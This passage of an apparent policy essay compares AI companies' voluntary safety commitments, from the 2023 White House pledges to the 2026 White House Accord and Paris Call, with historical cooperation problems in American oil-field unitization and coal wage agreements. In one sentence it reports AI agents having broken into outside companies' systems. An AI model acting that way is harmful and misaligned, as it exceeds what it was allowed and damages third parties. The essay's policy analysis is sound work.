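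Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the public disclosures of all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

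A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. The company may still have good security, which it has an obvious reason not to describe. Wang and colleagues also note that some of the sixteen build products on other companies' models, so several promises do not apply well to them. The scores are therefore weak evidence that companies broke their word, but much better evidence that rivals could not tell whether they had kept it. A developer willing to keep a promise only if the others did too learned very little from what they published.

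Five days after the first signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This is the kind of small first exchange that Buchanan and Tullock recommend, since no member has much to gain by holding it up. But the Forum publishes guidance and cannot impose a safety standard on an unwilling member by vote.

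### Seoul: common promises, private limits

The Seoul commitments, as written, went further. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *AI safety institutes form network* that sixteen companies agreed to assess their frontier models for potential harms, to set thresholds at which those harms become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not mitigate. The British government's list of signatories included xAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, bringing the total to twenty.

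Industry pledges rarely include a promise not to build something. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a safeguard is good enough. The companies also had to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several missed the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and published a finished version in August.

A company that breaks the Seoul commitments mainly risks embarrassment. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing the safety details only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The dispute ended there because the commitments name nobody who could rule on it.

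*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the summit against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

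The scores are low partly because the study held AI companies to the demanding standards of aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their methods. The study also graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The 52 per cent figure is more informative because it does not depend on a comparison with those industries. At least one developer had already accepted each of the practices behind that figure, but no developer had accepted most of them. Agreeing on a common minimum could have raised every company's score without anyone having to invent new practices, although each company would have had to pay for practices it had so far avoided.

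### The European code and its refusers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which places duties on every company that offers such models in Europe. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of these models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of the most capable ones. Under the third chapter, developers write a safety framework, test for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, normally bring in independent evaluators, report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, and notify the Office of serious incidents.

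Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act, and predicted that it would hold back frontier models in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that other parts would damage innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI accepted all three chapters. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

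Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still obey the Act. Meta has to show by other means that it complies, as xAI does for transparency and copyright. A signatory that departs from the Code commits no separate offence, but it loses its simplest way to prove compliance. If it has also broken the Act, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the power to fine a year later.

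This arrangement greatly reduces free riding inside the European market, because a company that doesn't sign the Code must still satisfy the law another way and saves only the difference between the two. It also makes the two refusals poor measures of how much each company would give up for safety. xAI signed the chapter most related to catastrophic risk and rejected those least related to it. It could do this because the Code was split into chapters, and it probably would not have signed a single text.

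### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

A year later the American government chose a text without a law. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, after months in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. It describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems;
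- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to develop standards, which connects the Accord to the plans made in 2026 for a common standards body.

Trump called the document "morally binding". According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test, and companies don't have to publish the results. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor, receive a bad report and keep it private without violating the document.

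Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nvidia signed although its main business is chips, so the fact that Microsoft and Amazon sell other companies' models as well as their own may not explain why they did not.

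Semafor and Politico reported that Mark Zuckerberg thought of the Accord and circulated the draft, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. Zuckerberg described it to reporters as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Meta had refused the EU Code the year before, so one of the more reluctant companies seems to have drafted the Accord. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, also signed and told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

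The Accord's signatories have since agreed to some deadlines. Officials met them on 3 December, with SpaceX, which owns xAI, attending in xAI's place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported, citing a White House statement, that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by that day. The deadlines make a failure easier to see, but the statement attaches no consequence to missing one.

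### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 ten companies signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Canadian prime minister's office listed them as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Its list, carried in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), also includes six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News also counted Japan among the first endorsers. Japan took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which may be why Global News included it.

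The declaration's signatories commit to more openness than the Accord's do. Developers promise to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, to build in ways to shut them down, and to strengthen internal oversight. All the signatories agree to put non-sensitive evaluation results into a common format and a public repository, and to improve warnings about serious incidents. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability rules for large-scale damage. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents these commitments as building on earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments.

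If the repository appears, outsiders could compare companies without piecing together whatever each chose to reveal, which would fix part of what Wang and colleagues found wrong with the 2023 promises. But the declaration contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, so the repository would not show which results are unacceptable. The declaration also has no legal force. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it "will never work" without regulators to follow it up.

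Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, nor did the American and Chinese governments, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion. Not signing is weaker evidence of opposition than Meta's open refusal of the EU Code. A company may object to the text, still be reading it or never have received an invitation, and the declaration remains open to new signatures. An objection to outside evaluation or incident reports is unlikely to explain Google's absence, since Google had already accepted both in the EU Code. As non-signatories, two of the largest developers have no obligations under the only 2026 text that calls for published results.

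### Anthropic's conditional pause

Companies face the same pressures when they make commitments alone. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Under the policy, the company would pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, if its safeguards had not kept up with their dangers. A revision in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger point without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but committed to first confirm that the risk had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly.

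Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, greatly broadened the exception. It is built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and it no longer promises a pause whenever safeguards are inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic will continue development if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*, and there is a strong case for calling Anthropic's change a retreat. A promise to pause restrains a company only when it would lose ground by pausing, which happens when a rival is close behind. Anthropic made the promise while the dangerous models were still hypothetical and withdrew it as they arrived. Other companies and governments had treated the policy as a template, so its revision also weakened the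 argument that a commercial developer could bind itself.

On the other reading, Anthropic declined to bear alone the burden of a measure that would benefit everyone. It was in A's position in the five-developer example, and on Polborn's assumption, pausing alone would not even have reduced the risk. The 2024 exception rests on nearly the same reasoning.

The second reading explains well why the old promise did not last, but it does less to justify making a lead the condition. At most one developer at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so if every company adopted Anthropic's rule, all of them could continue during a close race, when a shared pause would be most useful. A promise to pause if named rivals also pause would bind them all together, much like a minimum participation clause. But the companies would have to agree on what counts as pausing and check one another, whereas Anthropic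 can judge for itself whether it has a lead.

### Whether companies sign only what they already do

AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large laboratories, argues that every signatory to the Accord already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and that the 308-word text is less demanding than what the same companies had been calling for in public that month. The newsletter sees the real benefit to the signatories in a line near the end: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the signatories would have written the rules and would comply from the first day, while smaller companies and developers of openly released models would have to set up the safety teams, evaluations and oversight from scratch.

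A safety team, an auditor and a board committee are largely fixed costs, so a law requiring them could raise rivals' costs even if it added nothing to the signatories' own. But that harm depends on a law that nobody has yet passed. The Accord's wording covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models, and a legislature could keep that limit.

Some signatories also agreed to things they were not already doing. In December the six companies accepted deadlines for forming internal teams and hiring auditors, which would have been pointless if all of them had finished. Seoul is stronger evidence. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks of this kind when the summit opened, and nine other companies published theirs afterwards. The approach of the EU's AI Act may have prompted some of them anyway, and a thin document takes little effort to write, but publishing a framework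 was new for them. The scores on protecting model weights point to a different failing, because most companies could not show that they were keeping the promise they had signed.

An agreement that only describes what companies already do would still be useful if it stopped them from abandoning those practices later. Anthropic's change of policy shows that companies sometimes do abandon them. For that purpose, the consequences of going back on the agreement matter more than how easy it is to sign.

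Supporters of the Accord say that its common wording creates a penalty for breaking it. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that, because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that fails to keep them. American law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, and the Accord's closing statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, could be false. Six companies have made the same statement, so a ruling against one would clarify what it requires of the other five.

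The reply works better for a promise to hire an auditor, which is easy to check, than for a promise of "robust" controls, where the commission would have trouble proving deception because robustness is a matter of opinion. A first deception case also usually ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys it. Cato itself has the opposite worry, that the government could punish companies it dislikes because its powers have no stated limits. According to AI Central, the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way of locking out competitors, so he may not be eager to enforce the promises that come out of it.

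Legislation has already followed common practice once. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies had made such frameworks familiar after Seoul, so lawmakers could require a document that already existed. The statute also applies to developers that never signed anything, whereas enforcing promises through the law on deception reaches only those that made them. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier laboratory ignored the Accord, and suggests that courts might eventually treat the text as industry custom. Until they did, there would be no promise by the laboratory to enforce.

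## Oil fields: unanimous consent against majority rule

American oil companies faced the choice between unanimity and majority rule decades before AI developers did, and Texas and Oklahoma settled it in opposite ways. A US landowner normally owns the minerals under the land and leases the right to extract them to an oil company. One reservoir may lie beneath hundreds of leases, and oil flows underground towards any well that lowers the pressure. Under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, so a company that leaves it in the ground for later may lose it to a neighbour.

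Each company therefore drills many wells and pumps quickly. This raises costs and leaves oil trapped underground, because fast pumping lowers the pressure and releases the dissolved natural gas that keeps the oil fluid and helps push it up. The economists Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, cite a federal board's 1926 estimate that competing companies recovered 20 to 25 per cent of the oil, while controlled pumping could recover 85 to 90 per cent.

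The fullest remedy is unitization, in which the companies hand the whole field to one operator and divide the proceeds by agreed shares. The operator has no neighbours competing for the same oil, so it can drill fewer wells and keep the pressure up. If each company's share of the costs equals its share of the revenue, all of them want the plan that earns the most in total. Yet by 1947 only 12 of some 3,000 American fields were run entirely by a single operator.

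### Quotas on five fields

Companies that could not agree on a unit often tried output quotas. Under a quota each company keeps its own wells, so nobody has to set a permanent value for each lease. Libecap and Wiggins used reports in the oil trade press to follow the five largest fields discovered in Oklahoma and Texas between 1926 and 1935. They measured concentration as the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same level of concentration.

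| Field | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yates, Texas | 1.9 | Private agreement within two months, with full compliance |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Private agreement within a month, later weakened by new entrants |
| Hendrick, Texas | 10.0 | No private agreement, but compliance with state quotas |
| Seminole, Oklahoma | 14.0 | No private agreement, but compliance with state quotas |
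| East Texas | 64.6 | No compliance except under military occupation in 1931 and federal controls in 1933 |

If the points of risk each developer can cut represent its size, developers A to E in the earlier example are equivalent to 4.4 equal companies, which would put them among the fields that managed a private agreement. However, five fields are too few to establish a threshold, and the equivalent number of companies can change quickly, as it did in Oklahoma City. The first agreement there covered a field that one company dominated. Drilling then spread into the city, where plots were small, and 57 more companies arrived in just over two years. The large companies had to ask the state to enforce quotas.

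Small companies also resisted quotas based on acreage, because some of their oil drained from their neighbours' land. To win them over, regulators often gave each well a quota, and the small companies responded by drilling more wells. In East Texas the daily quota fell from 225 barrels a well to 37 in fifteen months as the number of wells grew. A congressional committee later found that the quota rules were partly responsible for 23,000 unnecessary wells there, which cost $26,000 each. AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing to a limit on each model, which a company could escape by training more models.

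### Why companies disagreed over shares

Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, studied unitization using state and federal records for 1948 to 1975 and the negotiation files of a large Texas producer. The companies in a negotiation usually knew that a unit would raise total returns, but they fought over the formula for dividing them.

The formula had to last for the life of the field. Once a unit starts work, the operator closes some wells and uses others to inject water or gas, which changes where the oil flows. Nobody can then tell how much each lease would have produced by itself, so a company that accepts too small a share cannot use later production to prove it.

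Each company also knew its own part of the reservoir best, because engineers can observe only the rock immediately around a well and have to estimate the rest. On the Prentice field in west Texas, their estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped delay agreement for nine years. A company could share its records, but the others had reason to suspect that it was sharing them selectively. Libecap (2018), in *Douglass C. North*, reports that negotiations on seven major Texas fields took between four and nine years, and that one of the resulting units covered only 30 per cent of its field.

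Two companies can fail to agree even when both are honest. Suppose they share a reservoir of 100 million barrels. A trade journal's 1957 estimate, cited by Libecap and Wiggins, put recovery at 44 per cent in fully unitized fields and 39 per cent in partly unitized ones. The companies could therefore recover 44 million barrels under one operator, or 39 million if the field were only partly unitized. If each believes it would get 60 per cent of the smaller total, each insists on at least 23.4 million barrels. Together they demand 46.8 million, more than the fully unitized field could produce. Bargaining fails whenever both expect more than about 56 per cent of the smaller total.

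Disagreements over the value of leases don't cancel out across a field, because a company joins readily if its private data look worse than the public estimate and waits for a larger share if they look better. The holdouts therefore tended to own the most productive leases, whose value was also the hardest to estimate. A company with land across the field lost from the delay on its other leases, so large companies usually pressed for agreement, while small ones with a single good lease resisted. Side payments helped little, because any company could claim that its own lease was better than it looked.

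As a field emptied, the estimates converged and agreement became easier, but by then much of the avoidable waste had already occurred.

### Texas, Oklahoma and federal land

Texas required every company to consent to a unit. Its antitrust laws effectively prohibited units until 1949, when the legislature allowed voluntary ones. It did so after strengthening the unanimity rule to satisfy small producers. When a company refused to join, the state's Railroad Commission, which regulates oil, commonly approved smaller units that excluded it. The Slaughter field ended up with 28 separate units or operating areas. To stop oil from migrating between them, the companies drilled 427 injection wells along the boundaries at a cost of about $156 million.

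Oklahoma passed a compulsory law in 1945, after bills failed in 1941 and 1943. Once companies holding 85 per cent of a field agreed, the state's Corporation Commission could force the rest into the unit. The law gave the minority some protection by covering only fully developed fields and exempting any field discovered more than twenty years earlier. The high threshold also gave moderately large minorities a veto.

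Opponents tried to repeal the law in 1947 and challenged it in the state's supreme court, but both attempts failed. By 1951, one of the first compulsory units, on the West Cement Medrano field, was producing an estimated 70,000 barrels a day more than it would have without unitization. That year the legislature reduced the threshold to 63 per cent with little controversy. Votes were still weighted by acreage, so a few large companies could bind many small ones. With the earlier voting weights for A to E, A, B and C could bind D and E at 63 per cent, but at 85 per cent they would need the support of D or E.

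Wyoming's oil lay largely on federal land, where companies usually formed a unit before anyone had found oil. A majority was enough to form one. The government encouraged these early units by extending the leases of companies that joined and exempting unitized land from its limit on how much one company could lease. As landowner, it received part of the proceeds, so it gained directly from reducing waste.

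Libecap and Wiggins calculated how much of each state's output came from units covering a whole field.

| Year | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| 1951 | 53% | 11% | 2% |
| 1955 | 55% | 25% | 4% |
| 1965 | 70% | 30% | 16% |
| 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

### How much of the difference came from the voting rule

The order of the three states fits the theory, but they differed in more than their voting rules. After adjusting for average field size and how much of each state's oil was already gone, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that regulation put Oklahoma 14 percentage points ahead of Texas in 1975 and 37 points ahead at the average values for the whole period. Wyoming's lead was close to 60 points on both measures. Their method attributes any remaining difference to regulation, so it cannot separate the effect of Oklahoma's law from the effects of the state's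 other features.

One such feature is land ownership. MacDonald, in *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation*, drew random samples of fields from both states and found units on 25 per cent of Oklahoma's fields but only 4 per cent of those in Texas. A single company controlled every lease in 18 per cent of the Oklahoma fields and 65 per cent of the Texas ones, so those fields needed no agreement. If they are excluded, and assuming none was counted as a unit, the rates rise to about 31 and 11 per cent, and the gap narrows from sixfold to less than threefold. Among the largest fields, where one-company control was rare in both states, 91 per cent had units in Oklahoma and 46 per cent in Texas. The apparent effect of the law is therefore smaller after accounting for land ownership, but it does not disappear.

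The Texas figures also leave out partial units, the fifteen largest of which produced 26 per cent of the state's oil in 1971. Adding the 14 per cent from fieldwide units gives 40 per cent, slightly more than Oklahoma's fieldwide share of 35 per cent. Weaver (1986) similarly found that Texas had achieved substantial unitization, even though by 1985 it was the only producing state without a unitization statute. Texas companies still cooperated under the unanimity rule, but they often ended up with several small agreements where one large one would have recovered more oil at lower cost.

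The laws also reflected the companies they governed. Libecap and Wiggins argue that small producers had more political power in Texas, especially after the East Texas discovery, and used it to keep the unanimity requirement. MacDonald suggests that Oklahoma accepted a stronger law partly because fragmented ownership was a worse problem there. On either account, Texas might not have matched Oklahoma's results by copying its statute, because opponents could have weakened it in practice.

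Evidence from inside Oklahoma avoids some of these difficulties. In a random sample of 261 units for which the files recorded the level of support, 134 had support of between 67 and 99 per cent. Under a unanimity rule, those units would have failed unless they won over the dissenters or shrank. The other 127 had everyone's consent, although some companies may have agreed only because they expected the majority to force them. The change in 1951 is weaker evidence. Oklahoma's share more than doubled in the next four years, but it had already been rising, and it fell back to 18 per cent by 1959.

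### Agreeing before anyone finds oil

Majority voting alone cannot explain Wyoming's lead, because Oklahoma had it too. Libecap and Wiggins attribute the lead mainly to timing, and evidence from older federal fields supports this. Where companies had drilled on federal land before forming a unit, negotiations dragged on and often broke down, as in Texas, even though the government offered the same exemption from its acreage limit. Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, had no unit until 1939, 22 years after its discovery.

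Suppose five companies lease equal areas above the same 100 million barrels, but none has drilled yet. Each can expect a fifth of the oil recovered, or 8.8 million barrels with a full unit and 7.8 million with a partial arrangement, so all five have reason to sign. Now suppose drilling shows that half the recoverable oil lies under one company's lease. That company expects 19.5 million barrels without a full unit and will refuse an equal share of 8.8 million. The total gain from cooperating is unchanged, but one company now knows that equal shares would leave it worse off.

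Federal units reduced this conflict by adjusting each company's share of the revenue as oil was discovered, using a method the companies had agreed on before they knew whom it would favour. Companies divided the costs of exploration by acreage, but only those with leases in areas with proven oil received revenue. A company that thought the operator was neglecting its land could drill there itself. If it found recoverable oil, it could demand that the land be added to the revenue-sharing area and recover a multiple of its drilling costs.

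AI developers know who has the most compute and which business models a given rule would hurt, but not which of them will first build a system that can do AI research without human direction. A rule requiring that developer, for example, to open the system to outside testers before using it further would be easier to accept now than after one company had pulled ahead. A standard could also tie duties to measured capability, so that they would apply to whichever company took the lead.

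A promise is easier to obtain early, but a company that later finds itself ahead will want to leave the agreement. Keeping it to its promise requires some other power. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, then qualified that promise once the dangers were closer. An oil company in a federal unit, by contrast, had signed a contract that a government agency supervised.

### Revenue can be divided, lower risk cannot

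Oil companies also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because a unit sells its oil and pays each member a share of the money. A company that Oklahoma forced to join still received its share, and a larger share could compensate a company with a better lease. Even so, Smith and Libecap (2000) argue in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that in some cases no unit plan leaves every party at least as well off, so that forcing one through must hurt somebody.

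Lower risk brings in no revenue for the developers to share, and they cannot transfer their own safety to one another. If the other four outvoted E, they could compensate it for its loss of 10 only from their ordinary profits.

The developers would also struggle to tell what they had gained from the standard. Oil engineers could check an estimate by drilling, and disputes over the value of leases faded as fields aged. But a year without an AI disaster is consistent with a risk of either 1 or 10 per cent, so a developer that thinks the danger is small could go on believing that the standard had achieved nothing, even if everyone had followed it.

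## Coal: a wage agreement undone by mines outside it

An oil unit that covers a whole field keeps outsiders from reaching the oil, but a coal agreement doesn't stop outside mines from competing, because a factory in Chicago can burn coal from Illinois or West Virginia. In January 1898 mine owners and miners from Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and western Pennsylvania, a region called the Central Competitive Field, agreed on a common wage scale. The arrangement lasted, with interruptions, until 1927. By then most American bituminous (soft) coal came from non-union mines.

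### Why mine owners wanted a common wage

Wages were the largest part of the cost of a ton of coal, so an operator (a company that ran a mine) could undersell its rivals by paying less. Suffern (1915) reports in *Conciliation and Arbitration in the Coal Industry of America* that this competition drove down the pay for digging a ton from the thin seams around Pittsburgh from 79 cents in 1893 to about 50 in 1897. Operators gained little, because the price of coal in the four states also fell, by between 11 and 18 per cent in six years. One Pittsburgh company, which paid 10 cents a ton less for digging than any other in the district, testified that it made $8,000 on an investment of $1 million.

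Coal operators did not want to pay higher wages unless their rivals did too, just as AI developers do not want to take on safety costs unless their rivals do. But the operators wanted what Olson would call an exclusive good. They gained from a higher coal price, which buyers paid, and any outsider could take sales from the operators at that price.

The first agreement, made in 1886, collapsed as its members left one by one. Operators in southern Illinois refused to join. They had thicker seams and cheaper freight to Chicago, so they undersold the operators in northern Illinois, who left in 1888. That put Indiana's operators at a disadvantage, and they left in 1889. The remaining operators, in Ohio and Pennsylvania, proposed dumping a sixth of their coal in the north-western markets until the Illinois operators came back, but they soon disagreed among themselves.

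The second attempt followed a strike in July 1897. The United Mine Workers had fewer than 10,000 members and could not afford to hold a convention, yet at least 150,000 men stopped work when it asked them to. The operators conceded higher wages and an eight-hour day. In return, the union promised them "all possible protection" against competitors that paid less than the agreed wages. It could call a strike at any mine that broke the agreement, and its president threatened to do so in 1900. AI developers have no comparable partner that supplies something they all need and has promised to withhold it from a company that breaks the rules.

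### Eight delegations, each with a veto

Operators and miners met in a joint conference, usually in January, before the old contract ran out. Each state had eight votes, four for its operators and four for its miners. Both groups in every state had to agree on any main question affecting the wage scale, and the conference could never suspend that rule, so with four states present, each of the eight delegations had a veto. In 1898 a minority wanted to give each state one vote on the drafting committee for every five million tons it had mined in 1896. The majority objected that no state should have conclusions forced on it. Weighting votes by tonnage would have mattered only if some members could outvote others.

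If the full conference of several hundred people could not agree, it passed the question to a committee of 32, which could pass it to one of 16. The smallest committee kept no minutes. Suffern thought this made both sides less guarded and less partisan, so they could give up demands they had defended in public.

Unanimity worked for several years mainly because the alternative was a strike that would cost both sides money. In 1904 the operators demanded a 15 per cent wage cut. After a ballot of the whole membership, the miners accepted a smaller cut of 3 to 5 cents per ton dug by hand.

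Two years later the conference deadlocked. The Pittsburg Coal Company offered to restore the higher wages of 1903, but operators in the other three states refused. The union then signed with each willing company, and by July every operator was paying the 1903 rates. Operators could veto the joint agreement, but the union could still secure the same terms one company at a time.

In 1910 the Ohio operators blocked a wage increase that the Pennsylvania operators were ready to give. According to the Indiana operators, one Ohio district expected to negotiate a cut of 4 cents a ton locally. Each state then settled separately. Ohio had a better alternative and used its veto to escape a rule that suited the other members, much as D could in the five-developer example.

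### Equal terms for unequal mines

The agreement was supposed to let mines compete on equal terms. But mines differed in seam thickness and distance from customers, so operators and miners disagreed about what should be equal.

In an invented example, a miner in a thick seam digs 5 tons a day and one in a thin seam digs 3. Freight to the same city costs 30 cents a ton from the thick-seam mine and 40 cents from the thin-seam mine. The conference could choose any of three rules.

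| Rule | Pay per ton, thick / thin | Miner's daily pay, thick / thin | Mining pay plus freight per ton, thick / thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pay per ton | 60¢ / 60¢ | $3.00 / $1.80 | 90¢ / 100¢ |
| Same daily pay | 48¢ / 80¢ | $2.40 / $2.40 | 78¢ / 120¢ |
| Same delivered cost | 70¢ / 60¢ | $3.50 / $1.80 | 100¢ / 100¢ |

Equal daily pay would probably close the thin-seam mine. Setting wages to equalize delivered cost would keep both mines open, but men doing similar work would earn very different wages, and every change in freight charges would mean renegotiating them. The actual scales were compromises. In 1886 the rates ran from 56½ cents a ton in one part of Illinois to 95 cents in another. From 1898 the conference set rates for a few reference districts and left each state to work out the rest.

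The worst dispute concerned Illinois. Operators there paid for all the coal a miner dug, while most others could choose to pay only for lumps too big to fall through a screen with 1¼-inch gaps. Illinois operators also saved less by using machines. In 1903 the rate for a ton cut by machine was 19½ cents below the hand rate in Pennsylvania but only 7 cents below it in most of Illinois.

Illinois operators asked the conference to equalise these terms or send the dispute to arbitration. Their own miners would not give up what they had won in earlier strikes, and operators elsewhere had no reason to surrender an advantage. Because decisions had to be unanimous, either group could block a change. After five years without a remedy, the Illinois operators stayed away from the 1908 conference, and the other three states made an agreement without them. Illinois returned in 1912, after the parties had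 adjusted the disputed terms.

AI developers would face a similar choice. They could agree to run the same tests, to spend the same share of their budgets on testing, or to spend whatever amounts would leave their competitive positions unchanged. Identical tests would favour a large developer, which can spread the cost over more sales. Spending the same share would require the largest developer to spend the most. Nobody could calculate the amounts that would preserve competitive positions without knowing each company's costs.

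### The mines that never joined

West Virginia's miners sent delegates to the 1898 conference, but the other delegates refused to seat them because their employers had not come. The conference already regarded the state's absence as the most likely cause of a future collapse. At the time, West Virginia and Kentucky sold only about 600,000 tons a year in competition with the four states. By 1910, according to an estimate in Suffern, competing non-union coal equalled half the coal burned in northern and western Ohio, eastern Indiana and Michigan. West Virginia's total output rose from 2.5 million tons in 1882 to 50 million in 1912.

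Strikes in the four states helped the outsiders. In 1894 and 1897 West Virginia operators raised wages to keep their men working and sold coal to the customers of the closed mines. The coal was good, and many of those customers kept buying it afterwards. So the union's main way of enforcing the scale also gave business to companies that did not pay it. As the non-union fields grew, strikes hurt coal buyers less and hurt the operators and miners in the agreement more.

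The union tried repeatedly to organise West Virginia. It had 206 members there in 1897 and about 5,000 after a campaign in 1901. In 1902 most of the state's miners went on strike. Companies brought in non-union workers, and judges banned union meetings near the mines and jailed organisers. Only the Kanawha district, with about 8,000 miners, won a contract. The operators of neighbouring Cabin Creek accepted the next contract in 1904, but then told their men they did not have to pay union dues. The union lost the strike that followed.

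Suffern took much of this history from the union's own convention reports, but he also gives reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. Farm workers found mining wages attractive, and the mountain population had little experience of acting as a group. Employers added to these difficulties by using armed guards and by recruiting immigrants through agents who misled them about their destination. The state's immigration commissioner was on a coal company's payroll.

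Some operators in the Central Competitive Field also owned mines in West Virginia. Suffern reports that some of those who complained loudest about West Virginian competition had used their own coal from there to take over the local market of an Illinois mining town, and the town's mine had to close. These same operators were the union's strongest opponents in West Virginia. They remained in the agreement while producing coal at mines it did not cover. An AI developer might similarly stay in an agreement while training models in data centres outside its reach.

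In 1912 operators in the four states asked for a return to the lower wages of 1904 so they could compete. The union replied that West Virginia's operators would then cut wages further, which would preserve the gap and leave miners everywhere poorer. This was a strong argument against cutting wages, but it did not solve the problem of sales lost to West Virginia. The two sides settled on a small wage increase and resolved to seek changes in antitrust law that would let operators agree on coal prices.

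### The Jacksonville agreement

The First World War gave the union a foothold in parts of West Virginia and eastern Kentucky, but the union soon lost much of it. It could still stop about 73 per cent of the country's soft-coal capacity in a 1922 strike. In February 1924, at Jacksonville, Florida, union leaders and operators from the Central Competitive Field renewed the existing wages for three years, with a basic rate of $7.50 a day.

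Non-union operators were free to cut wages, and did. Within weeks of the signing, Johnstone (1924) had predicted in *The Miners Must Fight*, an article in a radical labour monthly, that companies would shut union mines and move production to non-union fields. He thought they would bring it back once they had rid the industry of militants. The first part was right. By the winter of 1924–25, non-union fields were producing about 60 per cent of the country's soft coal. In western Pennsylvania, where operators felt the competition most, some union mines stopped working at the agreed rate before the contract ended, while Ohio's operators kept to it until the last day.

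When the contract expired on 31 March 1927, the operators refused even a temporary wage scale, and about 200,000 miners stopped work, according to the news report *200,000 Soft Coal Miners Are Idle*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later described the Jacksonville agreement as the last basic agreement with the Central Competitive Field. The union had about 400,000 members in 1920 but only 84,000 dues-paying members in 1929.

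### How much the wage scale was to blame

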